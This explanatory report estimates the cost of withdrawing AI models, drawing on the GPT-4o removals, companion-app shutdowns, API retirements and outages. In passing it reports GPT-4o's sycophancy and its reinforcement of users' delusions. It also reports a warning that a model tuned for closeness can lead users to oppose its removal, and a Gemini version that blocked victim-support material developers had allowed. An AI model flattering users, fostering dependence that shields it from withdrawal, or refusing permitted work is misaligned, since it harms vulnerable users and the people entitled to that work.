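# Model deprecations and API outages as evidence of the cost of withdrawing AI

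## What withdrawing an AI model means, and how its cost can be estimated

Withdrawing an AI model means ending or suspending access to it while people are using it. AI companies routinely switch off old models to free computing capacity for new ones. Governments have begun to withdraw models too. In June 2026 the United States forced Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, to suspend two of them for 19 days. People also sometimes lose access because a service fails, without anyone deciding to withdraw the model.

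Model deprecations and API outages are the closest thing to evidence on a decision that may be much harder. Suppose a widely used model is involved in a serious safety incident. For example, someone uses it to attack a hospital network, or software agents running on it do damage that their operators cannot stop. Somebody in the company or in government then has to decide whether to withdraw the model, and perhaps others the company trained in the same way, which may share the fault. Leaving them running risks a second incident, but withdrawing them breaks whatever depends on them, so the person deciding needs at least a rough estimate of that disruption. A estimate that is far too high could keep a dangerous model running, while one that is far too low could cut people off from something they had no way to replace.

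### How people reach a model

A language model consists mainly of its weights, a very large set of numbers that the developer sets by training. The developers of the leading commercial models keep the weights private and run the models in data centres, where users send requests over the internet, so the developers can withdraw a model. If a developer has published the weights, anyone with a copy can keep running the model whatever the developer later decides.

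Most individuals use a chat app such as ChatGPT, where the company chooses which models to offer. Software firms mostly use the API, which lets their software send requests to a model, and each request specifies which model to use. Some organisations buy access through a cloud reseller such as Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud. Many people also use a model through a coding tool or customer-service system that another firm has built on it.

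A model can be withdrawn from one of these routes and stay available on another. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 but kept it in the API. The retirement dates in Anthropic's *Model deprecations* apply only to the platforms that Anthropic operates; Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed service set their own. According to AWS's *Model lifecycle*, most models on Bedrock get six months' notice and the rest get 45 days. Anthropic emails its customers before a retirement, but people using another firm's product find out only if that firm tells them.

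### Versions, snapshots and families

Companies replace models quickly. Anthropic has historically deprecated most of its models about a year after release, according to its help page *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations*.

A version is a numbered release, such as Claude Sonnet 3.5. A snapshot is a fixed, dated copy of a model that does not change until the provider retires it. One release can have several snapshots, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 had two, from June and October 2024. Anthropic has since dropped the dates from its model names, but its *Model IDs and versioning* states that each name still refers to a single fixed snapshot. Other names are pointers, which the provider can move from one snapshot to another. OpenAI's *Changelog* describes "chat-latest" as a name for the newest model in ChatGPT, with regular updates to the underlying snapshot. A firm that builds on a pointer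 gets a changed model without asking for one, while a firm that builds on a snapshot keeps the same model until the retirement date, when it loses access entirely.

A family is a group of related models that a company releases under one name or number, such as OpenAI's GPT-6.2, which includes Astra and Sol. These are commercial labels, so the models affected by a fault won't necessarily be the ones in a single family. Some customers also pay to fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned versions on the same schedule as the base model, so these customers lose both.

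Even a snapshot's behaviour can change over time. Anthropic keeps the weights fixed but changes the systems around them, including the classifiers that screen for unsafe use, and this can cause small differences in behaviour. Changing these systems is also an alternative to withdrawing the model during an incident. For example, tighter screening might contain a narrow fault.

### Deprecation, retirement, outage and ordered suspension

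A deprecation is a provider's announcement that it will retire a model, usually with a date. The model keeps working until retirement, when it stops answering requests. Companies use these words inconsistently. OpenAI's developer pages call retirement "shutdown", Amazon calls it "end-of-life", and OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* uses "deprecated" for models that were no longer in the app.

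An outage is an unplanned period in which a service fails or works very badly. Users generally expect the model to return soon, and it generally does. In an ordered suspension, a government requires the provider to cut off access for some or all customers, and users may get no warning and no date for the model's return.

A company that withdrew its own model after an incident would probably not give the usual notice, so its users would be in much the same position as under an ordered suspension. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models, three for specialised variants and perhaps two weeks for previews, "unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline". Routine retirements therefore probably understate the disruption an emergency withdrawal would cause. Outages come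 without warning, as an emergency withdrawal would, but they end too soon to show what people do when a model remains unavailable.

### The net cost of withdrawal

It is tempting to add up everything that people do with a model and call that the loss. This would be right only if they had nothing else to turn to. Usually they have a substitute, meaning the best other way of doing the task: another model, other software or a person. The net cost of withdrawal is what they lose compared with using that substitute, plus the switching cost, which is the one-off labour, testing and approval that the move requires. For each use of the model:

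net cost = (value with the model − value with the best substitute) × time until a full replacement + switching cost

Both values are rates, measured in hours saved or money per day. Full replacement happens when the model returns or something equally good for that use becomes available. If the substitute changes before then, the cost is calculated separately for each stage. The total cost is the sum over all uses.

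If 100 staff at a firm each save an hour a day with a model, and the model is off for 10 days with no substitute, the firm loses 100 × 1 × 10 = 1,000 hours. The loss is smaller if, after two days, the firm switches to a substitute that saves each person 45 minutes a day and takes 200 hours of work to set up. The firm then loses 100 hours on each of the first two days, or 200 hours. On each of the other eight days it loses 15 minutes per person, or 25 hours, which adds another 200. With the 200 hours of set-up, the total is 600 hours. If the firm had set up the same substitute before the model went off, it would have lost 25 hours a day for all 10 days, and the total including set-up would have been 450 hours.

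| Situation | Days 1–2 | Days 3–10 | Set-up | Total hours lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No substitute | 200 | 800 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Substitute arrives after two days | 200 | 200 | 200 | 600 |
| Substitute ready in advance | 50 | 200 | 200 | 450 |

Whether the firm should switch depends on how long the model is unavailable. Once running, the substitute recovers 75 hours a day, so it takes nearly three days of use to make up for the 200 hours of set-up. The firm would do better to wait if the model returns after four days, but to switch if it returns after five. When the model goes off, the firm may not know how long it will be unavailable.

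The difference between the two values can also be negative. When a company retires an old model and a better one costs the same, the customer's only loss may be the cost of switching, which later gains may offset. Some uses have no substitute, however capable the newer models are. Anthropic lists researchers' loss of access to models for ongoing and comparative studies among the downsides of retirement, and a study that compares a particular model with its successors needs that model.

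*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports what ten frequent users in South Korea, six of them students, fell back on when asked to go four working days without any language model. The participants kept diaries and were interviewed afterwards. They went back to ordinary search engines and found choosing keywords tiresome. They also asked other people for help, which many had avoided because they felt it was a burden, and two found this help better than the model's. They accepted rougher writing, put off some tasks until the study was over, and dropped others.

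These responses affect the formula differently. Slow searching lowers the value of the substitute, and a helpful colleague raises it. If the model comes back, postponing a task adds only the cost of the delay. Participants also reported some gains, such as a clearer grasp of their own reasoning and a stronger sense that the work was theirs. They had often underestimated how long tasks would take without a model, so a firm that asks its staff what they would lose may underestimate the cost. The results from ten volunteers can't be used to estimate the cost for anyone else, and the volunteers were probably not the people with the most at stake that week. One student said that a coding assignment due in those four days would have kept them out of the study.

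### Four features of a withdrawal

The formula points to four features that make one withdrawal costlier than another.

Notice is the time between the announcement and the loss of access. In the worked example, having the substitute ready in advance saves 150 hours, although the set-up work is the same. Notice also lets users migrate alongside their ordinary work instead of during an emergency. Migration means moving software and working habits from one model to another, including the testing and rewriting this needs.

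The breadth of a withdrawal depends on what stays available. OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT was narrow, since newer models stayed in the app and GPT-4o stayed in the API, where its remaining snapshots run until 14 January 2027. Withdrawing a whole model family also removes the closest substitutes. Withdrawing all of a company's models sends its customers to a competitor, which requires new contracts and perhaps new security approvals. If all the customers switch on the same day, the best substitute may not have enough capacity for them.

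The total loss grows with the length of the withdrawal, but not proportionally. If a model is unavailable for a few hours, people can wait, and much of the delayed work still gets done. Over weeks, postponed tasks pile up, but people also find better substitutes and get used to them, so the daily loss may rise for a time before it falls.

How well a substitute works depends on the use as much as on the model. OpenAI advises developers to run representative requests through the old and new models and compare outputs, speed and cost before switching, which in effect measures the substitute's quality for their own use. The comparison is more personal for people attached to a model's manner. Anthropic suggests writing instructions that bring back some of an old model's style, but concedes that such strategies "can only go so far".

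### Why the available numbers are poor measures of cost

If one of the leading companies withdrew its AI models, a great many people would now be affected. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, uses data from Ramp, a company that handles corporate spending. It reports that more than half of the American businesses in Ramp's records paid for an AI product or service that month, and that Anthropic had become the provider with the most paying businesses, among those covered.

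These figures depend heavily on the counting method. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026), a 2025 study by OpenAI researchers and academics counted logged-in accounts and, for users who weren't logged in, browser cookies, so one person could be counted several times. It is unclear whether OpenAI still counts this way. For businesses, the US Census Bureau's survey gives a much lower share than Ramp's payment data, with 24.6% of firms using AI in the two weeks to 4 October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, puts the share at 18% of firms around the turn of the year, but at 32% when larger employers are given more weight.

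A usage share is a weak guide to cost because it records who uses AI but not what they would lose without it. A firm that could switch to a second supplier in an afternoon counts the same as one that has rebuilt its work around a single model. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries, which found that 69% of their firms used AI. The executives averaged 1.5 hours of use a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. If they were right, many of those firms could have lost their models in early 2026 with little disruption. But executives may not see what their staff do with AI, and a survey from the start of 2026 will understate dependence at the end of the year if use has kept deepening. That seems likely, because OpenAI's *How ChatGPT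 adoption has expanded* reports that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than when they started.

Complaints about a model's withdrawal come from the people who mind most and are willing to say so in public, which is why attachment to GPT-4o was so visible. A firm that spends 200 hours on a migration has little reason to post about it. People also complain to try to get a model back, so the volume of complaints partly reflects whether they think the company might give in.

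Outage reports from users and providers' status pages count service failures, not the work that stopped. A customer with failover, which automatically switches requests to another model or provider when the first one fails, may lose almost nothing during an outage that looks severe to the provider. The cause of an outage can also disrupt services other than AI. When Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, failed in November 2025, ChatGPT went down along with many other services, so nobody could attribute that day's losses to the loss of AI alone.

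Natural experiments provide better evidence. These are events outside the researchers' control that cut off access for some people, or at some times, but not others. Comparing outcomes with and without access accounts for substitutes without researchers having to guess at them, because people who lost the model could use whatever else they had. The result still depends on how much notice people had, how widely the event cut access and how long it lasted, so the effect of losing one provider for a few hours cannot simply be scaled up to estimate the effect of losing several for a year.

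## OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT, 2025–2026

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT twice. In August 2025 it gave no warning and restored the model for paying users within days. In February 2026 it gave 15 days' notice and did not reverse the decision, although protest posts on X peaked higher than in August. Both times, a newer model was available in the same app, so the protests were largely about what the newer model did not replace.

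### The removal and return in August 2025

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and kept it as ChatGPT's default model for 451 days (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*), so many people used it without choosing it. On 7 August 2025, the company launched GPT-5 and began removing GPT-4o and seven other models from the app. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out the next day that there was no deprecation period (2025, *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*). When an account received GPT-5, the older models disappeared from it, and old conversations reopened in whichever GPT-5 model OpenAI considered closest. OpenAI wanted to remove the model menu because many users had stuck with the default and never tried anything better.

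Complaints filled ChatGPT's forum on Reddit within hours of the removal. On 8 August Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised there to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers and to watch usage before deciding how long to keep it. By 12 August every paying user had it in the menu again, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future deprecation. He also conceded that it had been a mistake to suddenly deprecate models people depended on in their workflows, as Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* records.

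Most of the people affected were free users, who never got GPT-4o back. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users at the time, and GPT-4o had been the default for most of them. The total has kept growing since, so GPT-5 and its successors were evidently good enough to keep the great majority of users. But the total does not show how many people left, or how many stayed but were worse off.

### The retirement in February 2026

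From September 2025, ChatGPT could switch to another model in the middle of a conversation if the subject was sensitive or emotional, even when the user had selected GPT-4o. People who valued GPT-4o mainly for such conversations therefore lost some of their access to it about five months before OpenAI retired it.

On 29 January, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. The company said it had restored the model in August 2025 because some Plus and Pro subscribers needed more time to move uses such as creative work, and preferred the model's warmth. It had since adjusted the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and added controls for warmth and enthusiasm. The vast majority of usage had moved to GPT-5.2, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

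Customers on the Business, Enterprise and Edu plans got more time than individuals. They could keep using GPT-4o until 3 April, about nine weeks after the announcement, inside Custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular purpose.

The replacement models were also still changing. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that on 10 February, three days before GPT-4o's retirement, the company made GPT-5.2 Instant "more measured and grounded in tone". On 11 March it retired GPT-5.1, one of the models it had adjusted in response to GPT-4o's users. Anyone who switched from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1 on the last possible day had to switch again 26 days later.

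### What remained in the API

Both removals applied only to ChatGPT, so people willing to use a developer tool or a third-party chat app could still reach GPT-4o through the API. But OpenAI had kept updating the ChatGPT version, and developers could use that version only through the pointer chatgpt-4o-latest. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan favorite GPT-4o model* reported that developers had about three months to move off the pointer. OpenAI removed it on 17 February, four days after retiring GPT-4o in the app. Wu notes that OpenAI never issued a dated snapshot of the later version, so the newest GPT-4o left in the API dated from November 2024.

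OpenAI is also retiring the older snapshots of GPT-4o. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) lists the original May 2024 snapshot among the models due to end that day, and Batista's *Fim de uma era* (2026) reported four days later that the shutdown had gone ahead. On 14 October, OpenAI announced that the last two snapshots would end in January 2027, which gave developers three months' notice instead of the promised six. It recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement.

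Some users now want a permanent copy of GPT-4o. In October 2026 a campaigner proposed that OpenAI publish the model's weights as an archive, without the training data or methods, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. Publication would add little to OpenAI's running costs, since users would host the model themselves, but the company could no longer withdraw it.

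### What users said they had lost

Users described roughly three kinds of loss. Some had learned GPT-4o's quirks and written prompts that suited it, and the change broke their work routines. Others missed its style. Willison quotes a Reddit user who relied on GPT-4o for creative collaboration, roleplay and emotional nuance, and who found GPT-5 different enough to affect their work. These two losses can overlap, because style affects the quality of some kinds of work. A third group, including one user who wrote "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," felt that they had lost a companion, often one with a name.

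Huiqian Lai's *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) tries to measure how common each complaint was in 1,482 English posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o, collected from 6 to 14 August 2025. Two people read every post and marked which of ten features it contained, such as companionship or productivity. About 13% of the posts expressed what Lai calls instrumental dependency, meaning that the model was part of how someone worked. About 27% expressed relational attachment, and 6% expressed both. Well over half the posts had none of the ten features.

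The two readers agreed on about 95% of their decisions, but much of this agreement could come from marking nothing, since most posts lacked any given feature. They averaged about 0.51 on Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement expected by chance and has a maximum of 1. Lai prefers another measure because kappa falls sharply for rare features, and on that measure the readers scored 0.93. The boundary between the two kinds of dependence is also unclear, because the codebook lists one-sided emotional bonding under instrumental dependency while the results count it as relational.

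Wu's collection is much larger, with 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model in dispute, to code the posts. About 40% of the posts it could interpret gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o. Wu compared the model's coding of these reasons with a human reader's on 200 posts, and agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.52 to 0.80 for the six main categories. Wu had not yet checked the other codes this way, so their shares are less certain.

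| | Lai | Wu |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 6–14 August 2025 | August 2025 to March 2026 |
| Posts and accounts | 1,482 from 381 accounts | 61,846 from 6,270 accounts |
| Who coded them | Two people | GPT-4o mini, with a partial human check |
| Shares below are of | All posts | Posts that gave a reason |
| Work or practical support | 13% | 11% |
| Style or quality of responses | Not separated | 31% |
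| Trust, support or companionship | 27% | 37% |
| No equivalent alternative | Not separated | 28% |

The percentages in the two columns are shares of different totals, and a post could count under more than one heading, but relationships came up much more often than practical work in both analyses. Wu's category for practical support also includes shared history with the model, and 63% of the posts in it also gave trust or emotional support as a reason. Posts about purely practical losses therefore made up less than 11%.

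This ranking applies only to people who posted under the hashtag, and workflow losses were probably more common among all users than in these posts. They were also easier to repair, because prompts need rewriting only once, whereas a person who misses a companion may go on missing it however good the next model is.

Some of the anger was about how OpenAI made the change. In Lai's sample, 28% of posts that mentioned losing a choice also used the language of rights, compared with 15% of other posts. The share was 52% among the 31 posts with the most coercive wording, such as "forced", but that is too few posts to establish a threshold. Posts that mentioned losing a choice did not clearly use more language about friendship or grief. Wu found that the most common demand was for OpenAI to explain itself and answer for its decisions (46% of posts that made a demand), followed by restoring or keeping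 access (42%). Only 1% asked for compensation or similar redress. A company could reduce this kind of anger by giving notice and reasons, even if it still withdrew the model.

### How many people chose GPT-4o

OpenAI's figure of 0.1% of users choosing GPT-4o on a given day may understate the model's following among paying users, because free users could not select it. The announcement does not state which users OpenAI counted or how many were subscribers. If OpenAI counted all ChatGPT users, the share among paying users was 0.1% divided by the fraction of users who paid. That share would be 4% if 2.5% of users paid, 2% if 5% paid, and 1% if 10% paid. If OpenAI counted only paying users, the share was 0.1%.

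News reports widely put the number of people choosing GPT-4o at 800,000. OpenAI's announcement contains no head count. The figure comes from applying a daily share, 0.1%, to a weekly total of 800 million users. If the 0.1% was a share of daily users, fewer than 800,000 people chose GPT-4o on a typical day, because fewer people use ChatGPT in a day than in a week. If it was a share of paying users, and there were 40 million of them, the number was 40,000. However, a daily figure undercounts people who chose the model only once or twice a week.

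The figure's date matters as much as its base. OpenAI published it after GPT-5 and its successors had been the default for more than five months, so it covers people who kept returning to an older model after most others had left. It is a reasonable guide to how many people would miss GPT-4o in February 2026, but a poor one to how many minded in August 2025, when OpenAI removed the model while it was still the default. A company that had to withdraw its most popular model after an incident would be in the same position as OpenAI in August 2025.

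Probably few of the people who still chose GPT-4o posted about it. Even if there were 800,000 of them, the 6,270 accounts in Wu's collection would be less than 1% of that number, and some of those accounts may have belonged to people who no longer had a subscription. OpenAI could see how people who didn't post used the model, but nobody has published what they thought.

### Earlier withdrawals of companion apps

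Before GPT-4o, most evidence on how withdrawing an AI harms users attached to it came from companion apps, which offer a simulated friend or partner. On 3 February 2023 the Italian data protection authority ordered the company behind one such app, Replika, to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. The company responded by removing erotic roleplay for users everywhere, and Replika's characters began answering sexual messages with "let's change the subject". On 24 March the company let people who had signed up before February go back to the earlier version.

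De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, collected 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023 and used software to classify their tone. Negative posts rose from an average of 23 a day before the update to 141 a day after it, while positive posts rose from 24 to 60. Posts mentioning mental-health concerns rose from 4 in total (0.13% of posts) to 63 (0.65%). The word "refund" appeared in 3 posts before the update and 321 afterwards.

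Negative posts made up a larger share after the change, and no similar shift occurred at the same time of year in 2022 or around another Replika update in June 2023. The removal therefore likely caused the change in tone, although the researchers acknowledge that this part of their work cannot establish causation. They counted posts and did not track individuals, so their results do not show how many people's health got worse.

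They also ran an experiment in which 320 users of companion apps imagined an update. Those told that their companion had turned cold and rejected them rated their mourning at 51 on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with 8 for those told that nothing had changed. When the company in the scenario offered a way back to the old version, mourning after the cold update fell to 39. OpenAI made a similar offer to paying users in August 2025. That offer probably helped, but the experiment suggests that restoring a model does not undo all the distress. People imagining an event may also misjudge how they would react to a real one.

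Another app, Soulmate, closed completely in September 2023, with about a week's notice to users, according to Al-Sibai's *Lonely Redditors Heartbroken When AI "Soulmate" App Suddenly Shuts Down*. Jaime Banks, a researcher at Syracuse University, obtained ethics approval within about a day and so could question users before and after they lost access, according to Scientific American. In *Deletion, departure, death* (2024), Banks analysed written answers from 58 volunteers. Most described a complex experience that they likened to a death or regarded as one. An account from Syracuse University's iSchool adds that a few were merely disappointed while others were deeply distraught. The sample was small and self-selected, and there was no comparison group, so the study shows the range of reactions but gives little evidence of how common each one was.

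Most of the Soulmate users coped by saving their companion's character and recreating it on another platform. GPT-4o's campaigners seldom talked about doing this. Only 2.3% of the posts that Wu could interpret were mainly about alternatives, and Lai found few accounts of people moving elsewhere. Lai attributes this to campaigners identifying the companion with the model itself, as the user who wrote about Rui did, so that no other service could supply it. If this is right, how much users lose depends heavily on whether they see the companion as a character, which they can recreate elsewhere with some effort, or as a particular model, for which they say there is no substitute.

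Some people switched to a newer model while grieving GPT-4o. Sixth Tone, a news outlet based in China, described a woman who held an online funeral for GPT-4o, which she regarded as her husband. She had wanted to cancel her subscription but reluctantly took up GPT-5.2 under a new name, so she would appear in OpenAI's usage figures as a successful migration.

By September 2026, the systematic review *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* (Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues, 2026) had screened 977 records and found 14 studies of what happened when a companion AI changed or disappeared. Users commonly described distress at separation, depressive symptoms and grief resembling that after a breakup. The reviewers stress that the evidence does not establish dependence on a companion as a clinical disorder. They included only open-access studies, and because they excluded practical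 assistants, their conclusions apply to only some of ChatGPT's users.

Governments are now deliberately ending some AI companions. Chinese rules that took effect on 15 July 2026 ban services that induce emotional dependence. That day, Alibaba and ByteDance ended the companion features of their chatbots, Qwen and Doubao. According to Sixth Tone, Alibaba shut off Qwen's feature immediately, while ByteDance gave Doubao users three months to move their characters to a sister app. Some of those users doubted that their characters would be the same after the move.

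### Harm that the removal may have prevented

Some users' attachment to GPT-4o was probably not good for them, which weakens the case for counting it as a loss. In April 2025 OpenAI reversed an update to the model after four days because it had made the model sycophantic, or overly agreeable. Shortly before launching GPT-5, the company admitted that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. It later presented lower emotional reliance as one of GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o.

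Newspapers found cases that suggest how such harm could happen. According to Platformer, a *Wall Street Journal* analysis of 96,000 ChatGPT conversations posted online found dozens in which the chatbot made delusional claims that users appeared to believe. The *New York Times* examined 300 hours of conversation between ChatGPT and a man who briefly believed he had discovered a formula that could take down the internet. A psychiatrist who read parts of it thought he showed signs of a manic episode. Neither analysis isolates GPT-4o, and the *Journal*'s conversations went back to May 2023, a year before the model existed. The analyses show that the danger was real, but they don't indicate how many people GPT-4o harmed.

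If the model was harming a user, losing it hurt that user less than they reported, and may even have helped them. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of GPT generations, relays a researcher's warning that a model tuned for emotional closeness can lead its users to oppose its removal. Loud protest would then be partly a result of the fault that justified withdrawing the model. However, a company could abuse this argument to dismiss any complaint. Many posts were about creative work, broken promises or the right to choose a tool, and these complaints don't depend on delusion. Of the posts in Wu's collection that made a demand, 13% objected to outsiders demeaning GPT-4o's users, for example by portraying them as addicted or delusional.

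The people the model harmed may also have been those hurt most by its sudden removal. Willison cites Casey Fiesler, a professor who noted that someone already relying on a model for life advice could suffer from losing it without warning. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) argues that ending such a relationship is often necessary, and that the harm comes from cutting people off without help or a say in how it ends. This suggests withdrawing a sycophantic model gradually when it is safe enough to do so, for instance by closing it to new users first.

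OpenAI had already taken a narrower step by moving sensitive conversations to other models. This reduced the risk without ending access, though 21% of the posts that made a demand opposed such changes to the model's behaviour. Nobody knows how much either measure helped. Lai and Wu studied posts and did not follow users afterwards, so their work cannot show whether people who lost GPT-4o became lonelier, recovered, or switched to another chatbot with the same faults.

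### How much dependence the episode shows

The episode can be read as evidence that people had come to depend deeply on GPT-4o, or that a small, vocal group pushed a large company into a reversal. Lai's data support the idea that the group was small, since the ten most active accounts wrote 28% of the posts and over half of the accounts posted only once. OpenAI attributed the reversal to feedback from a subset of Plus and Pro users.

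The volume of protest does not explain OpenAI's decisions well. Posts using #keep4o peaked around the February retirement, but the company did not reverse it. The August complaints probably came from a wider range of users, including subscribers who had lost other models and people with broken workflows who cared little about GPT-4o's personality. Restoring the model in August was also fairly easy because OpenAI was still running it for API customers. The August reversal is therefore weak evidence of how large the loss was. After a safety incident, bringing a model back would mean accepting the original danger again, so a company would resist the same pressure much more strongly.

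| | August 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice in ChatGPT | None | 15 days |
| Who was using GPT-4o | Most users, by default | Paying users who selected it |
| Substitute | GPT-5, launched the same day | GPT-5.2, with a choice of tones |
| API | No change | Version used in ChatGPT ended four days later |
| Outcome | Back for paying users by 12 August | Permanent in ChatGPT |

The February retirement went more smoothly, but too much else had changed to attribute this to the 15 days' notice. The adjusted successors probably helped people who had missed GPT-4o's style. The months in between probably helped even more, because subscribers had almost half a year to try GPT-5 with the old model still available. They could know from 8 August that OpenAI was watching usage to decide how long to keep GPT-4o, and most had stopped using it before the company set a date. OpenAI has since given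 subscribers longer formal notice, with 30 days for GPT-4.5 and 90 days for o3, both announced in May 2026.

The loss was probably severe for a small share of users and minor for most. A small share of ChatGPT's users can still be hundreds of thousands of people, whose loss would barely show in an average. OpenAI could reduce the disruption for people who had to move their workflows by giving them time and a better successor. A better successor did not help people who wanted GPT-4o itself. Advance notice let them say goodbye and save their conversations, but it did not give them a substitute.

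An emergency withdrawal would lack most of what made the February 2026 removal easier. After the August backlash, Platformer argued that AI companies should never again cut off a model without warning, except where there is a risk of catastrophic harm. Under that exception, users would be in roughly the same position as ChatGPT's free users on 7 August 2025, who got no notice and could not switch back to the old model. Those users did get GPT-5 the same day, but if a whole model family were withdrawn, there might be no immediate replacement.

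## Retired API models and the work of moving software to a replacement

When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, people still had a newer model in the same app. But software that uses the API requests a particular model by name, and when the provider retires that model, the requests usually fail until somebody changes the code.

An API retirement is a mild form of withdrawal because developers usually know the date weeks or months ahead, the provider recommends a successor, and the old model keeps running while they test the new one. But *When the Model Retires* (2026), a study of open-source applications, found that in about 80% of cases, developers replaced a retired model only once requests to it were already failing. Late migration was more common where the provider had given less notice. For most of these applications, the retirement had much the same effect as a withdrawal without notice.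 Commercial software probably does better, since open-source projects often have no paid staff.

### What happens to a request after the date

After a model is retired, Anthropic's API returns a 404 error ("not found") and Microsoft's Azure cloud returns a 410 ("gone"). Unless the developer has written code to handle the error, the feature that used the model stops working. The people affected may never have chosen the model. Make, a platform for building automated workflows, warned customers in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that any workflow using Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4 would fail after that date.

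Google now often sends requests for a deprecated model to a newer one. On 8 October 2026, Google deprecated Gemini 3.7 Flash and began routing requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. This keeps software running, but on a model that the software's developer may never have tested.

On 6 May 2025, Google released a new preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro and redirected requests for the March preview to it, although the March preview had its date in its name. In the forum thread *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, one developer posted a log showing that a request for the March version had returned an answer from the May one. Jack Darcy, an Australian developer, had built apps that turn survivors' accounts of sexual violence into reports for legal use. Techzine's *Google's new AI model harms victim support* reported Darcy's complaint that the new version blocked this material even when the developer had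 set the filters to allow it. Some users got stuck during intake interviews with clients.

Google acknowledged the report without explaining the cause. It had labelled both versions as previews, which carry few guarantees. Still, an error message might have done less harm here than the redirect, because the app would have failed before anyone began telling their story.

### The providers' written policies

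The four companies give developers very different amounts of warning.

| | Notice | Request after the date | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months, 3 for specialised variants, perhaps 2 weeks for previews | Fails | Shorter notice for safety or compliance; some customers may buy continued access |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days | 404 error | None listed |
| Google (Gemini API) | Recently from none to 103 days | Often goes to a newer model | Not stated in its changelog |
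| Google Cloud | Date announced once the next stable version is out | Usually a 404 error | None listed |
| Microsoft Azure | Date set at launch, 18 months ahead, with a reminder at least 60 days before | Goes to a newer model or returns a 410 error | Shorter notice for security or compliance; no extensions |

Microsoft appears to give the most notice, since customers can look up a model's retirement date from the day it launches. But Microsoft names the replacement only 90 to 120 days before that date, because a model chosen earlier might no longer be the best option. Customers who reserve their own capacity can test the replacement in their region for only about 30 days. The time developers have to move their software is therefore much shorter than the notice period.

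Microsoft automatically moves standard deployments to the new model unless the customer has opted out, in which case the deployments stop working. Customers with reserved capacity must migrate their deployments themselves.

A model can also have different retirement dates on different platforms. Microsoft retired two GPT-4o snapshots from its standard deployments on 31 March 2026, six weeks after OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT, while OpenAI's own API kept one of them until January 2027. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a customer asked Google why one of its platforms listed a retirement in October 2026 while another listed no date.

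In an emergency, the exceptions to the retirement schedule matter most. A summer 2026 version of OpenAI's *Deprecations* promised "as much notice as reasonably possible" if safety or compliance required an earlier retirement, but the current page omits that promise. OpenAI also tells developers that they may be able to buy dedicated capacity and keep using a model after its shutdown date. To withdraw a model completely after a serious incident, the company would have to switch off these private deployments as well.

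### How often models retire

OpenAI's page lists 56 models with shutdown dates from January to October 2026. More than half of the shutdowns fell on two days, 15 on 23 July and 17 on 23 October. The list includes aliases, fine-tuned versions, and image, speech and video models. One snapshot appears under two dates, and OpenAI now lists another for January 2027, so the true total is slightly lower than 56. OpenAI named no replacement for the video model Sora 2.

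Anthropic retired eight models between 5 January and 30 November 2026. It gave Claude Opus 3's users 189 days' notice, but it has given only 60 to 62 days for every deprecation since December 2025. Google's changelog records 13 shutdowns from January to 1 June, eight of them of preview models. These counts aren't comparable, because each company decides what to list as a separate model.

Some models last only weeks. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August and replaced it 56 days later. It launched Gemini 4 Argon as its most capable model on 13 October, but requests for Argon will go to Gemini 4 Carbon from 15 December, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's notes. On 18 September Google said its Gemini 2.5 models were not deprecated, but on 2 November it deprecated two of them with 29 days' notice.

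A developer who moves to the recommended replacement may soon have to move again. When OpenAI retired the pointer chatgpt-4o-latest in February 2026, it recommended gpt-5.1-chat-latest, which it shut down 156 days later. For GPT-5, which is due to leave the API on 11 December 2026, OpenAI first recommended GPT-5.6 Sol and now recommends GPT-6.1 Sol. Moving early gives more time for testing, but waiting may avoid a second migration.

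### One migration, step by step

Suppose an insurer's software uses a model to read claims sent by email, fill in a record for each one and draft a reply.

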